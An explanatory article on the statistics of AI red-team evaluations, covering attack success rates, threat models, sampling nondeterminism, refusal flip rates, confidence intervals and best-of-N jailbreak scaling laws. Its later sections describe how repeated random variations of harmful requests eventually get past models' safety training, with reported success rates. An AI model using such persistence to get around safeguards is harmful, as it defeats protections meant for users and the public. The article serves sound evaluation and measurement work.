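# Luck and variance in adversarial evaluations of AI systems

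## What an adversarial evaluation measures

An adversarial evaluation is a test in which people or programs try to make an AI system do something its developer wants it to refuse. It is also called red teaming, a term from military exercises and computer security, where a "red team" plays the enemy. AI developers run these tests before releasing a model and publish the results as evidence that the model is safe enough to release. Regulators have begun to rely on the same results.

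The result of an adversarial evaluation is often reported as a single percentage, the attack success rate (ASR). If attackers try to elicit 200 forbidden behaviors and succeed with 14, the ASR is 7%. This rate depends on the model, the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumptions about who attacks and with what means, and how the testers drew their sample. It is therefore not a property of the model alone, as Kaur (2026) explains in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A change in any of the other factors can change the rate even when the model stays the same. Working out how much of a result came from chance therefore requires first establishing what the test measured.

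### From a harmful request to a recorded success

Every adversarial evaluation has an attacker, a target and a judge. The attacker is the person, team or program that tries to make the system misbehave. The target is the AI system, including the language model, its settings and any filters around it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which describes the work of Microsoft's red team, warns that an attack on a bare model may fail against the finished product, and that testing the model alone will miss weaknesses in the parts around it. The judge is the person, simple program or other AI model that decides whether the attacker succeeded.

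An attack goal is a request that the attacker tries to get the target to fulfill. One example from the research literature asks for help creating a phishing website, a fake page that tricks people into handing over their passwords. The attacker sends the request to the target, either unchanged or altered, and the target responds. The judge compares the response with the original request and records a 1 if the attacker got what the request asked for and a 0 if not. This sequence is one attempt. The attacker may then try the same goal again or go on to the next.

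A language model can refuse an attacker's request on one attempt and answer the identical request on the next, because it draws each token (a word or a piece of a word) from a probability distribution.

Despite its name, the attack success rate is usually the percentage of goals achieved, not the percentage of attacks that succeed. Suppose testers make ten attempts at each of 100 goals and count a goal as achieved if at least one attempt succeeds. If 40 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, each on a different goal, the rate is 40%. If all 40 successes are on the same four goals, the rate is 4%.

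### Finding a failure and measuring how often it happens

Red teams traditionally looked for examples of failure. A single genuine success proves that the target can do the forbidden thing, and the developer can start on a repair without knowing how common the failure is. Microsoft's team, for example, built a working demonstration of an automated telephone scam with a leading language model at its core. Bullwinkel and colleagues insist for this reason that red teaming is not safety benchmarking. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test requests with a scoring rule, covers harms that are already defined, while a red team can find harms that are not.

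Measuring how often a system produces harmful responses takes different work from finding one. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a team that has seen one harmful response still does not know how likely the same request is to produce another. When they examined an image generator for gender stereotypes, they sent each request 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. A single picture of a secretary and a boss would have revealed almost nothing about the generator's tendencies.

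One successful attack can nearly settle whether a target is capable of a behaviour but leave its failure rate almost as uncertain as before. Kaur calculates that if a test procedure raises a false alarm with probability ε, a reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the target is capable of the behaviour by 1/ε, or 20 when ε = 0.05. But if the question is whether the target misbehaves once in 1,000 requests or once in 2,000, one harmful response among 520 requests multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by only 1.54. Kaur warns against comparing the two kinds of ratio directly, because they concern different questions.

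### The quantity behind the rate

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a position paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, gives the fullest account of what an attack success rate measures. It describes a hypothetical research team that tries a new attack method and an older one on the same system and gets success rates of 0.65 and 0.40. The new method clearly succeeded more often in this experiment. The claim that it is the better method also covers goals and responses that the team never tried, and it assumes that the success rate is the right measure of "better".

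They draw a parallel with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Doctors read these figures as estimates of survival among all the patients who might receive each treatment. Statisticians call the survival rate in that wider group the estimand and the rate in the trial the estimate. Even if the difference in survival were firmly established, people could still disagree about whether the new treatment was better overall, because side effects and cost also matter.

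An attack success rate is likewise an estimate, and Chouldechova and colleagues define its estimand through what they call a probabilistic threat model, M = (s, D, C):

- s is the success criterion, an ideal rule that settles for every possible response whether it counts as a success. For a company's usage policy, one can think of the verdict of an expert who knows the policy thoroughly.
- D is the distribution of goals: which forbidden requests matter, and how much weight each of them has.
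- C stands for the conditions, meaning the attacker's resources, information and constraints. One condition is whether the attacker may develop the attack on the target itself or only on some other model.

In the simplest case, with one attempt per goal, the estimand is

α = Pr[ s(R; P) = 1 ], with P drawn from D,

where P is the request and R is the target's response to it under the conditions C. In words, α is the probability that a goal picked at random from D ends in a genuine success. The experiment puts a working judge in the place of s and a finite list of requests in the place of D, and then counts.

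The conditions of an evaluation are easy to neglect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the make-up of the red team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools as factors that can significantly influence the outcome. Two evaluations that differ on these factors may be estimating different quantities, even if they use the same name for them.

One of the two requirements that Chouldechova and colleagues set for a meaningful comparison of rates is conceptual coherence, which means that it has to make sense to compare the estimands. A trial that compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one would fail this requirement, however many patients it enrolled. Red-team studies make a similar mistake when they compare a rate measured with many attempts per goal to a rate measured with one. Comparisons between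 kinds of harm can also mislead, since a system may show a higher rate for adult content than for hate speech merely because the people who wrote the requests made one set harder than the other. The comparison would be sound if both sets reflected what real users ask for, since the rates would then describe how the system behaves in actual use.

The other requirement is measurement validity, which means that the rate measures the intended estimand. It fails when the judge departs from s or the requests do not represent D. Chouldechova and colleagues found the second problem in a large comparison of attack methods by Chu and colleagues, which used 160 supposedly harmful requests. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of these "succeeded" on the first try without any attack. One request asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political activities category,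 answering one would clearly have broken OpenAI's usage policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. Many of the recorded successes may therefore have been acceptable answers, and a larger sample of such requests would only have estimated the wrong quantity more precisely.

A test can measure two versions of a model differently even when its procedure stays fixed. This happens, for example, if the developer trains the newer version on the test's own requests.

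The weakest point of the framework is probably D, the distribution of goals. A company can study its own logs to learn what ordinary users request, but nobody has comparable data on what rare and capable attackers want, so for the gravest harms the tester largely decides the distribution. Writing it down lets readers see and dispute that decision, but doesn't make it less arbitrary. Kaur objects that the diagnosis is qualitative and doesn't establish how large the gap in the evidence is or when more data would close it. That objection is fair, but calculating the gap requires an estimand.

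### Luck, skill, form and systematic error

Luck is the part of a result that would change if the testers reran the same test under the same conditions. In metrology, the science of measurement, the close equivalent is variation under a "repeatability condition", which means the same procedure, operators, measuring system and location over a short period. JCGM's *repeatability condition of measurement*, an entry in the international vocabulary of metrology, notes that the term has meaning only relative to a specified set of conditions. What counts as luck also depends on which conditions stay the same. If the rerun uses the same 100 goals, luck comes mainly from the random drawing of responses. If it uses 100 fresh goals from D, luck also includes which goals were drawn.

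Skill is the part of an attacker's results that carries over to new goals and new targets. It stays the same when the same attacker repeats the evaluation and changes when a different attacker takes over. Whether it counts as an error depends on what the evaluation is meant to estimate. If a company wants to know how its system would fare against this particular team, the team's skill is part of what it is measuring. If it wants to know how the system would fare against the criminals who will eventually attack it, the choice of team is a source of error.

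Form is the temporary condition of the attacker or the target during one test, as distinct from lasting strength. A human attacker may be tired, and a model on a provider's servers may perform worse at some hours than at others. Form will probably be the same in a rerun ten minutes later but may differ on another day. It is therefore hard to distinguish from a permanent trait within one session, but it averages out over many sessions, much as luck does.

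JCGM defines systematic error as the part of measurement error that "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner" when the measurement is repeated. A judge that mistakes a certain style of refusal for compliance will make the same mistake when the evaluation is repeated, and with any attacker who provokes that style. A better judge would remove the error, but *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks with AI judges, shows that adding test items does not reduce the error that comes from how a judge treats a particular system.

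Educational testing has a method for keeping such sources apart. Classical test theory works with one undivided error term, whereas generalizability theory gives raters, test items and occasions each a variance of their own, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains. Applied loosely to red teaming, the idea gives

measured rate = α + systematic error + skill + form + luck,

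where skill and form stand for departures from what is typical under the conditions C. The sum is a simplification, since an attacker who does well against one target may do badly against another. It does make plain that a single run supplies the number on the left and no means of dividing it among the terms on the right.

### A pass on Monday and a break on Friday

Suppose a company offers a chatbot running on another firm's model. On Monday a tester tries 50 attack goals, once each, and none succeeds. The company had decided beforehand to accept no successes, so the chatbot passes. On Friday a second tester tries 50 goals and one succeeds. The company concludes that the chatbot became less safe during the week.

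If the judge was right, Friday's success proves that an attack can succeed, regardless of Monday's results. The conclusion about a decline is much less certain, because luck alone could plausibly explain the difference between the two days. Suppose every attempt on both days has the same 2% chance of success, independently of the others. The probability of no success in 50 attempts is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 0.36, and the probability of at least one is about 0.64. The probability of no success on Monday and at least one on Friday is then 0.36 × 0.64, or roughly 23%, even though nothing has changed.

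The second tester may also have been better. Or the two tests may have measured different quantities, because Friday's tester had harder goals or more attempts at each.

The target's performance may also vary over time, as the testers' may. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave one fixed version of OpenAI's GPT-4o the same physics task ten times every three hours for about three months, with identical settings. Daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about 20% of the variance in its average score, and the difference between peak and trough was about 14% of the scale. There was no lasting upward or downward trend. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that providers may save computation when demand is high, but the study did not observe this directly. It covered one model and one physics problem, so whether refusals vary in the same way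 is a guess, but the day and hour of a test are still worth recording.

Systematic error could have made either result wrong. A judge that overlooks partial compliance might have missed a success on Monday, and one that flags harm too readily might have recorded a false success on Friday. If the same judge scored both days, a constant bias can make both results wrong, but it cannot by itself explain why otherwise identical tests came out differently.

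Finally, the company may be right that the target has changed permanently. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers can update a hosted model's parameters, safety policies or serving infrastructure without changing the name and address customers use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adds that an update made for one purpose can alter behaviour elsewhere, and cites evidence that further training on harmless data can erode a model's safety training. Such a change shifts α itself and is not a matter of luck or form.

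The company can narrow the list of explanations with modest effort. It can have a better judge score the saved responses from both days, which takes no new attacks. It can also ask Monday's tester to repeat Monday's test several times, with the same goals and the same number of attempts. If that tester now succeeds far more often than a 2% chance would predict, the second tester's skill isn't needed to explain the difference, and either the target or the first tester's performance has probably changed. If the repeats still fail while the second tester keeps succeeding on the same goals, skill is the more likely explanation. To distinguish a temporary change in the target from a permanent update, the company has to keep testing at different hours over the following weeks and see whether Monday's behaviour returns.

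## Chance in a single run

If a tester repeated a test with the same goals and an unchanged chatbot, the number of successes could still differ. Part of the variation comes from randomness in how the language model picks its words, and part from variations in the arithmetic of the computers that run it. Random choices in automated attacks add further variation.

### Why the same attempt can end differently

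A setting called temperature controls how a language model chooses each token. At temperature 1 the model samples from the probabilities it computed, at lower temperatures it favours the most likely tokens more strongly, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most likely one. Each token influences those after it, so an unlikely token near the start of a response can turn a refusal into an answer.

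A model's responses to the same prompt can vary even at temperature 0, which should remove chance. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* described an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered the same harmless question, about the physicist Richard Feynman, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

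The cause is rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change a sum. Starting from 10²⁰, a computer that adds 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, but one that subtracts first gets 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The same request can therefore get slightly different token scores because more people were using the server the second time. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, the computation can be repeatable for any given batch, but users don't control which batch their request lands in. When Thinking Machines Lab switched to routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. These routines were slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, the best version took 42 seconds for work that normally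 took 26.

At temperature 0, a rounding difference changes the chosen token only if the top two scores are almost equal, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out. At higher temperatures, *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding differences have a significant effect for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and a negligible one for those near 0 or 1. They therefore probably matter most for requests that a model could easily either refuse or answer.

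Commercial models differ in how much their responses vary at temperature 0. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Anthropic models. The rate of exact matches between responses was 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures don't measure how often a verdict would change, because the wording of a response can change without turning a refusal into an answer.

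### How often refusals flip

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often a model's responses to the same harmful request differ in whether they comply. Larsen sent 876 requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1, and a judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 responses. Among the five responses at temperature 1, the labels disagreed for 13% to 24% of requests, and even at temperature 0 they disagreed for 5% to 12%.

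It is easy to read too much into these percentages. Many flips were between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average flip rate over all 20 responses fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Some flips came from the judge, which occasionally gave identical responses different labels. A flip rate also rises with the number of repetitions, so a rate of 24% over five responses does not mean that a second attempt has a 24% chance of contradicting the first. The requests also contained no attack, and it is an open question whether larger models under attack flip as often.

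Instability varied widely by subject. For 89% of the requests involving copyrighted material, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label, whereas no request about self-harm was that unstable. Larsen suggests that models are less consistent when it is ambiguous what counts as harmful. The categories came from keyword matching after the fact, and only 15 requests concerned self-harm, so the contrast is suggestive at best.

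### The seeds of automated attacks

An automated attack typically makes random choices, such as which variants of a request to try. These choices depend on the seed, a number that starts the random number generator. Monteuuis and colleagues ran four automated attacks with five seeds each. In most of their set-ups, the highest and lowest success rates were at most 20 percentage points apart, but in one they were 50 points apart.

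The paper attributes the 50-point spread partly to its test set of only ten prompts, each worth ten points. Its appendix, however, gives the number of prompts as 1,000. If ten is right, even the 20-point spreads are unremarkable, because with an 80% chance of success on each prompt, the best and worst of five independent runs would differ by about 28 points on average. The experiment therefore shows that seeds matter, but not how much they would matter in a test of ordinary size. Monteuuis and colleagues recommend averaging over at least three seeds.

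The seed also affects what counts as a repetition. If the tester runs an attack once and then only resamples the target's response to the resulting input, every repetition depends on the luck of that one seed. To capture all of the luck, the tester has to rerun the attack from the start with a new seed each time.

### Intervals around a success rate

Suppose a tester draws K goals independently from the distribution D, makes one attempt at each, and has a judge that makes no mistakes. Every attempt then succeeds with probability α, and the number of successes X follows the binomial distribution:

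Pr(X = x) = [K! / (x! (K − x)!)] · α^x · (1 − α)^(K − x).

The standard error of the measured rate X/K, meaning its standard deviation over many reruns, is √(α(1 − α)/K). For α = 10% and K = 100 goals, it is 3.0 percentage points.

The simplest 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate. It works well for large samples and moderate rates, but for Friday's result of one success in 50 attempts, it runs from −1.9% to 5.9%, and a success rate can't be negative.

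The Wilson interval avoids this by asking which values of α would make the measured rate unsurprising. It keeps every α that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, with the standard error computed from α itself and not from the data. Solving that condition for α gives the limits

[ r + z²/2K ± z · √( r(1 − r)/K + z²/4K² ) ] / (1 + z²/K),

where r = X/K and z = 1.96. Monteuuis and colleagues prefer it because it stays valid for rates close to 0 or 1, which are common when a defence or an attack is nearly perfect.

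The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution rather than an approximation. Its lower limit is the success rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing at least as many successes as were observed, and its upper limit is the rate at which there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing that many or fewer. The interval contains the true rate in at least 95% of tests, but this guarantee usually makes it wider than necessary.

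| Successes | Simple interval | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 50 | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0.4% to 10.5% | 0.1% to 10.6% |
| 10 of 100 | 4.1% to 15.9% | 5.5% to 17.4% | 4.9% to 17.6% |
| 15 of 100 | 8.0% to 22.0% | 9.3% to 23.3% | 8.6% to 23.5% |
| 75 of 150 | 42.0% to 58.0% | 42.1% to 57.9% | 41.7% to 58.3% |

For most purposes the choice between Wilson and Clopper-Pearson matters much less than the number of goals.

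*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests usually use too few prompts. Its example, shown in the last row of the table, is a test with 150 prompts and 75 successes, which leaves a range of almost 17 percentage points for the true rate. Commonly used collections contain between 100 and 500 harmful prompts, and researchers often test on only part of a collection. The paper cites studies that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts. With 20 successes on 40 prompts, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about 34% to 66%.

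Beyer and colleagues also checked OpenAI's published claim that its o1 model resisted more attacks than existing models and refused fewer harmless requests. They estimated the underlying counts from a figure in OpenAI's paper and compared o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 313 harmful prompts, o1 behaved correctly 274 times and Claude 247 times, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.004). On 250 harmless prompts, the counts were 232 and 222, a difference that chance could easily produce (p ≈ 0.12). The public data therefore supported only the part of the claim about resisting attacks. Beyer and colleagues still accept both parts, because OpenAI had also tested on larger internal collections.

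Researchers have a good practical reason to keep tests small, since attacks can require a lot of computation. By Beyer and colleagues' count, one popular attack runs the target model 256,000 times for a single prompt at its default settings. They concede that 50 prompts can be enough to demonstrate a large effect. If a new attack succeeds on 45 of 50 goals and the old one succeeded on 5, researchers don't need a larger sample to show that the new attack is stronger on goals of that kind. But tests of this size are unreliable for ranking systems that differ by only a few percentage points.

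### More attempts or more goals

A tester with extra time can retry the same goals or write new ones. To see which helps more, let p be the probability that one attempt at a given goal succeeds, where p varies across goals with mean α and variance V. The tester makes n independent attempts at each of K goals, calculates the success rate for each goal, and averages those rates. This average estimates α, the success rate of a single attempt. The chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is a different quantity.

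For a goal with a given p, the share of successes varies around p with variance p(1 − p)/n. The value of p itself varies around α with variance V, depending on which goal the tester happened to draw. By the law of total variance, the total for one goal is the variance of p plus the average of p(1 − p)/n. Write W for the average of p(1 − p) over all goals. Averaging over K independent goals divides the total by K, so

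variance of the measured ASR = (V + W/n) / K.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same formula for language-model evaluations in general. When n = 1, V + W equals α(1 − α), so the binomial standard error is correct for single attempts even if some goals are far harder than others.

Suppose the success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters 0.4 and 3.6. The mean is 0.4/(0.4 + 3.6) = 10%. About half of the goals have a success probability below 4.3%, and roughly one in 44 has one above 50%. This shape is realistic. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) fitted beta distributions to twelve combinations of attacker, target and judge. Nine passed a test of fit, and in those the first parameter ranged from 0.15 to 1.44.

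For this distribution V = 0.018 and W = 0.072. With 100 goals the standard error of the measured ASR is

- √((0.018 + 0.072)/100) = 3.0 points with one attempt per goal,
- √((0.018 + 0.0072)/100) = 1.6 points with ten attempts per goal,
- √(0.018/100) = 1.3 points with an unlimited number of attempts.

Further attempts reduce the part of the variance that comes from W, but not the part that comes from which 100 goals the tester happened to draw. Miller therefore advises repeating the goals until W/n is much smaller than V and then stopping.

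If every attempt costs the same and new goals cost nothing, the standard error is smallest when each attempt uses a new goal. A thousand attempts give a standard error of 0.9 points when spread over 1,000 goals, 1.6 points over 100 goals, and 4.3 points over ten. But good goals do cost money, because somebody has to write each one and check that a successful answer would really be harmful. If preparing a goal costs as much as c attempts, the variance for a given budget is smallest at n = √(cW/V) attempts per goal. In the example, n is 2√c, so ten attempts per goal is best if a new goal costs as much as 25 attempts.

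The answer changes when the tester cares only about the goals on the list, as a developer might when checking whether a repair worked on 100 known failures. The choice of goals then adds no luck, so V drops out and only more attempts per goal can reduce the standard error. For 100 fixed goals with the probabilities in the example, the standard error falls from 2.7 points with one attempt per goal to 0.8 points with ten.

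The same example shows how individual results can change between runs while the overall rate hardly moves. If the tester runs the 100 goals twice, with one attempt per goal each time, about 14 goals on average will have a different result the second time. Most of these changes cancel, because some goals go from failure to success and others from success to failure, so the two overall rates will differ by only about 3 points on average. Many changed verdicts between two runs are therefore no evidence that the target has changed.

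A tester who makes ten attempts at each of 100 goals can calculate the standard error by averaging the attempts at each goal, then dividing the standard deviation of the 100 averages by √100. Treating the attempts as 1,000 independent results and using the binomial formula would give a standard error of 0.9 points when the real one is 1.6. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, avoids this mistake by grouping repeated samples.

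Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get rid of chance. If a model's probability of being right on true-or-false questions is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then V is 1/12 and W is 1/6 at temperature 1. At temperature 0, the model is always right on half of the questions and always wrong on the other half, so W falls to 0 but V rises to 1/4. A score based on one attempt per question is then exactly as imprecise as before, and more attempts no longer help. In other cases, lowering the temperature also changes the average score.

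Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests on two Llama 2 chat models at different temperatures. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures. But as the temperature rose, many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance of success to a small one. A test at temperature 0 therefore doesn't measure how a model behaves at temperature 1. Beyer and colleagues report that temperature 0 is the dominant setting in robustness research, even though the chatbots people use sample their responses.

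### Whether 10% differs from 15%

Suppose one system has a measured ASR of 10% and another 15%, each from single attempts at 100 goals. The variances of two independent rates add, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.10 × 0.90/100 + 0.15 × 0.85/100) = 4.7 points. The 95% interval for the difference is 5 ± 9.1 points, or −4.1 to 14.1. If both systems had the same true rate of 12.5%, a gap of 5 points or more would appear in about one comparison in three.

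The data don't prove that the systems are equally safe either. The second system could be slightly safer or a good deal worse. The tester would need nearly 700 goals for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 10% and 15% at the usual 5% significance level. *evalci* includes a calculator for such questions, which the tester can use before the first attempt.

Using the same goals for both systems usually makes the comparison more precise, because a goal that is hard to achieve against one tends to be hard to achieve against the other. Miller recommends analysing the difference on each question and calls the gain in precision "free". The variance of the difference falls by 2C/K, where C is the covariance between the two systems' success probabilities across goals. Even with pairing, the difference in this comparison is not significant at the 5% level. In the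 case most favourable to finding a difference, all ten goals that succeeded against the first system also succeeded against the second, and five more succeeded only against the second. If the systems were equally robust, each of those five goals would be as likely to favour one system as the other. The probability that all five favour the same system would then be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%.

### Goals that resemble one another

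All of these formulas assume that the tester draws the goals independently, but real collections often contain families of similar requests. Beyer and colleagues describe AdvBench's structure as highly repetitive, and they note that 20 prompts in another collection, HarmfulQA, ask how to use cultural studies for some harmful end. A target that refuses one request in such a family will probably refuse the others, so the others add little information.

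Survey statisticians measure the information lost to correlated results with the design effect, the factor by which the correlation increases the variance. If the goals come in groups of m, and results within a group have correlation ρ, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 100 goals in 20 groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 100 goals carry about as much information as 33 independent ones. At a success rate of 10%, the standard error rises from 3.0 to 5.2 percentage points.

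Miller shows that the effect can be large, using data from Anthropic models on ordinary capability tests. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for the grouping tripled the naive standard error. On RACE-H, which has roughly three questions per passage, the correction was only 10%. The number of questions therefore doesn't determine the size of the correction, and the tester has to calculate it by taking the product of the deviations from the mean for every pair of results in the same group and adding these products to the naive variance.

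Harmful requests are difficult to group because a list of attack goals has no labels, whereas the questions in a reading test are already grouped by passage. Larsen removed requests with almost identical wording, but this does not catch requests for the same thing in different words, or requests that share a subject. Copyright requests in that study were much more likely than most to get an answer, so the measured rate would have depended heavily on how many of them the collection happened to include. Sorting the goals by subject before the test and calculating the standard error by group is a reasonable minimum, although two testers who sort differently will get somewhat different standard errors.

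## How many attempts the attacker gets

An attacker who gets a refusal can usually try again, so an attack success rate (ASR) means little without the number of attempts allowed per goal. Researchers write that number after an @ sign. ASR@1 is the share of goals that an attacker achieves with one attempt at each, and ASR@N is the share achieved at least once within N attempts at each.

If one attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one success is therefore

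1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500. A single-attempt test can therefore make a goal look safe even when a persistent attacker would almost certainly achieve it.

The tester doesn't need to know p to estimate ASR@N for small N. If M attempts at a goal produced k successes, the chance that a random selection of N of those attempts contains at least one success is

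1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N),

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. With two successes in 100 attempts, the chance for N = 10 is 19%. Averaging this over all goals gives ASR@N, which is how Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, calculate it. The formula works only up to N = M, so it can't predict what a larger budget would achieve.

### Easy goals fall first

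The table compares two sets of goals, both with an average success probability of 10%. In the first, the set from earlier, the probabilities follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.4 and 3.6. In the second, every goal has exactly a 10% chance.

| Attempts per goal | ASR if every goal has a 10% chance | ASR if the chances vary (beta distribution) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% |
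| 100 | nearly 100% | 75% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 90% |

The two sets have the same ASR@1, but their ASR@N differs greatly at larger N. In the varied set, most early successes come from the easy goals. An attacker with a 50% chance per attempt at a goal will almost certainly succeed within ten attempts, and after a success, further attempts at that goal add nothing to ASR@N. The hard goals remain. About 29% of the goals in the set have a success probability below 1% per attempt, and about 11% have one below 1 in 1,000. Even 100 attempts at a goal with a 1 in 1,000 chance have less than a 10% chance of producing a success.

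The difference always goes in this direction. The function (1 − p)^N is convex in p for N > 1, so by Jensen's inequality its average over varied goals is larger than its value at the average p. A tester who measures an ASR@1 of 10% and puts p = 10% into the formula for a single goal will therefore overestimate ASR@N unless all goals are equally hard.

The 65% figure does apply to an attacker who picks a new goal at random from the varied set for each of ten attempts, because the probability of at least one success is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰. An attacker who would accept any harmful result is therefore more likely to succeed than one who wants a particular result.

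### The SABER scaling law

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* uses the beta distribution to predict ASR@N for budgets that are too large to test. Its method has the name SABER, for "scaling-aware Best-of-N estimation of risk". Write a and b for the two parameters of the distribution. (The paper calls them alpha and beta, but its alpha is not the single-attempt success rate α.)

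The share of goals that survive N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N over the distribution, whose density is

p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1) / B(a, b).

Here B(a, b) is the constant that makes the total probability equal 1. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only changes the exponent b − 1 into b + N − 1, so the integral is another constant of the same kind:

1 − ASR@N = B(a, b + N) / B(a, b) = [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] · [Γ(b + N) / Γ(a + b + N)].

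Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. For large N, the second bracket approaches N^(−a), which leaves the scaling law

ASR@N ≈ 1 − C · N^(−a), with C = Γ(a + b) / Γ(b).

In the example, C is 1.61, so the law gives the share of goals that survive 100 attempts as 1.61 × 100^(−0.4), or about 26%. The exact figure is 25%. The approximation is poor at ten attempts, where it gives 64% and the exact figure is 57%. The paper provides a correction for small N.

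The parameter a (alpha in the paper) describes how many of the goals are nearly impossible. For small x, the share of goals with a success probability below x is proportional to x^a. After N attempts, the attacker has achieved most goals whose success probability is well above 1/N and few of those far below it, so the share not yet achieved shrinks in proportion to N^(−a). To halve that share, the attacker needs 2^(1/a) times as many attempts, which is twice as many if a = 1, nearly six times as many if a = 0.4, and 32 times as many if a = 0.2.

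A small alpha therefore means that many goals are close to impossible and that extra attempts raise the ASR slowly. In a passage on planning budgets, the paper instead associates a small alpha with rapidly growing risk, which contradicts its own formula for the number of attempts needed to reach a given ASR.

### Rankings that depend on the budget

Since a varies between attacks, the better attack at one attempt can be the worse one at 100. The SABER paper compared two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, a trained attack model called ADV-LLM and a simpler method that submits random variations of each request. The fitted distributions imply an ASR@1 of about 27% for ADV-LLM and 15% for the random variations. By the 15th attempt, the random variations had overtaken ADV-LLM, and after 1,000 attempts they had achieved 93% of the goals, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. The fitted values of a were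 0.37 for the random variations and 0.16 for ADV-LLM, so ADV-LLM succeeded often on some goals but had almost no chance on many others.

The ranking of defences can also depend on the number of attempts. Zhang and colleagues tested two defences on Google's Gemma-2-9B with 100 goals and 100 attempts at each. One stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and the other 95.6%, so attacks succeeded about 20 times as often against the second. But over 100 attempts, attackers achieved 12 of the goals at least once against the first defence and 10 against the second. That difference could easily be luck, but the totals are close because the first defence's few failures were spread across many goals, while the second's were concentrated on a few. A developer who measured only single attempts would have thought the first defence far better.

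### Predicting a large budget from a small one

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) started the practice of reporting success against very large numbers of attempts. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent. Their method submits random variations of a harmful request until one succeeds or it reaches a set number of attempts. They tested 159 requests from HarmBench, with up to 10,000 attempts at each, and checked by hand the outputs that their judge flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, complied with 0.6% of the unaltered requests when asked once. With random variations, the success rate was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000.

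Hughes and colleagues also noticed that the negative logarithm of ASR@N falls roughly as a power of N, so it forms a straight line on log-log axes. They fitted this line to the first 1,000 attempts and extended it to the end of the experiment, at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and sound. The predictions missed the true rate by 4.6 percentage points on average and were consistently too low for models whose final rate was high. When ASR@N is close to 100%, its negative logarithm nearly equals the share of surviving goals, so this empirical line and the SABER law agree for large N.

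SABER needs less data. The tester makes n attempts at each goal, fits a and b to the counts of successes, and extrapolates from the measured ASR@n:

predicted ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^a.

In the running example, 75% at 100 attempts and a = 0.4 give the correct prediction of 90% at 1,000. For each of the twelve combinations of attacker, target and judge, the researchers made 10,000 real attempts per goal to establish the true rates. From 100 attempts per goal, SABER predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. This figure appears in the paper's abstract and matches the average of the twelve errors in its results table, but the introduction gives 1.25, which matches none of the tables.

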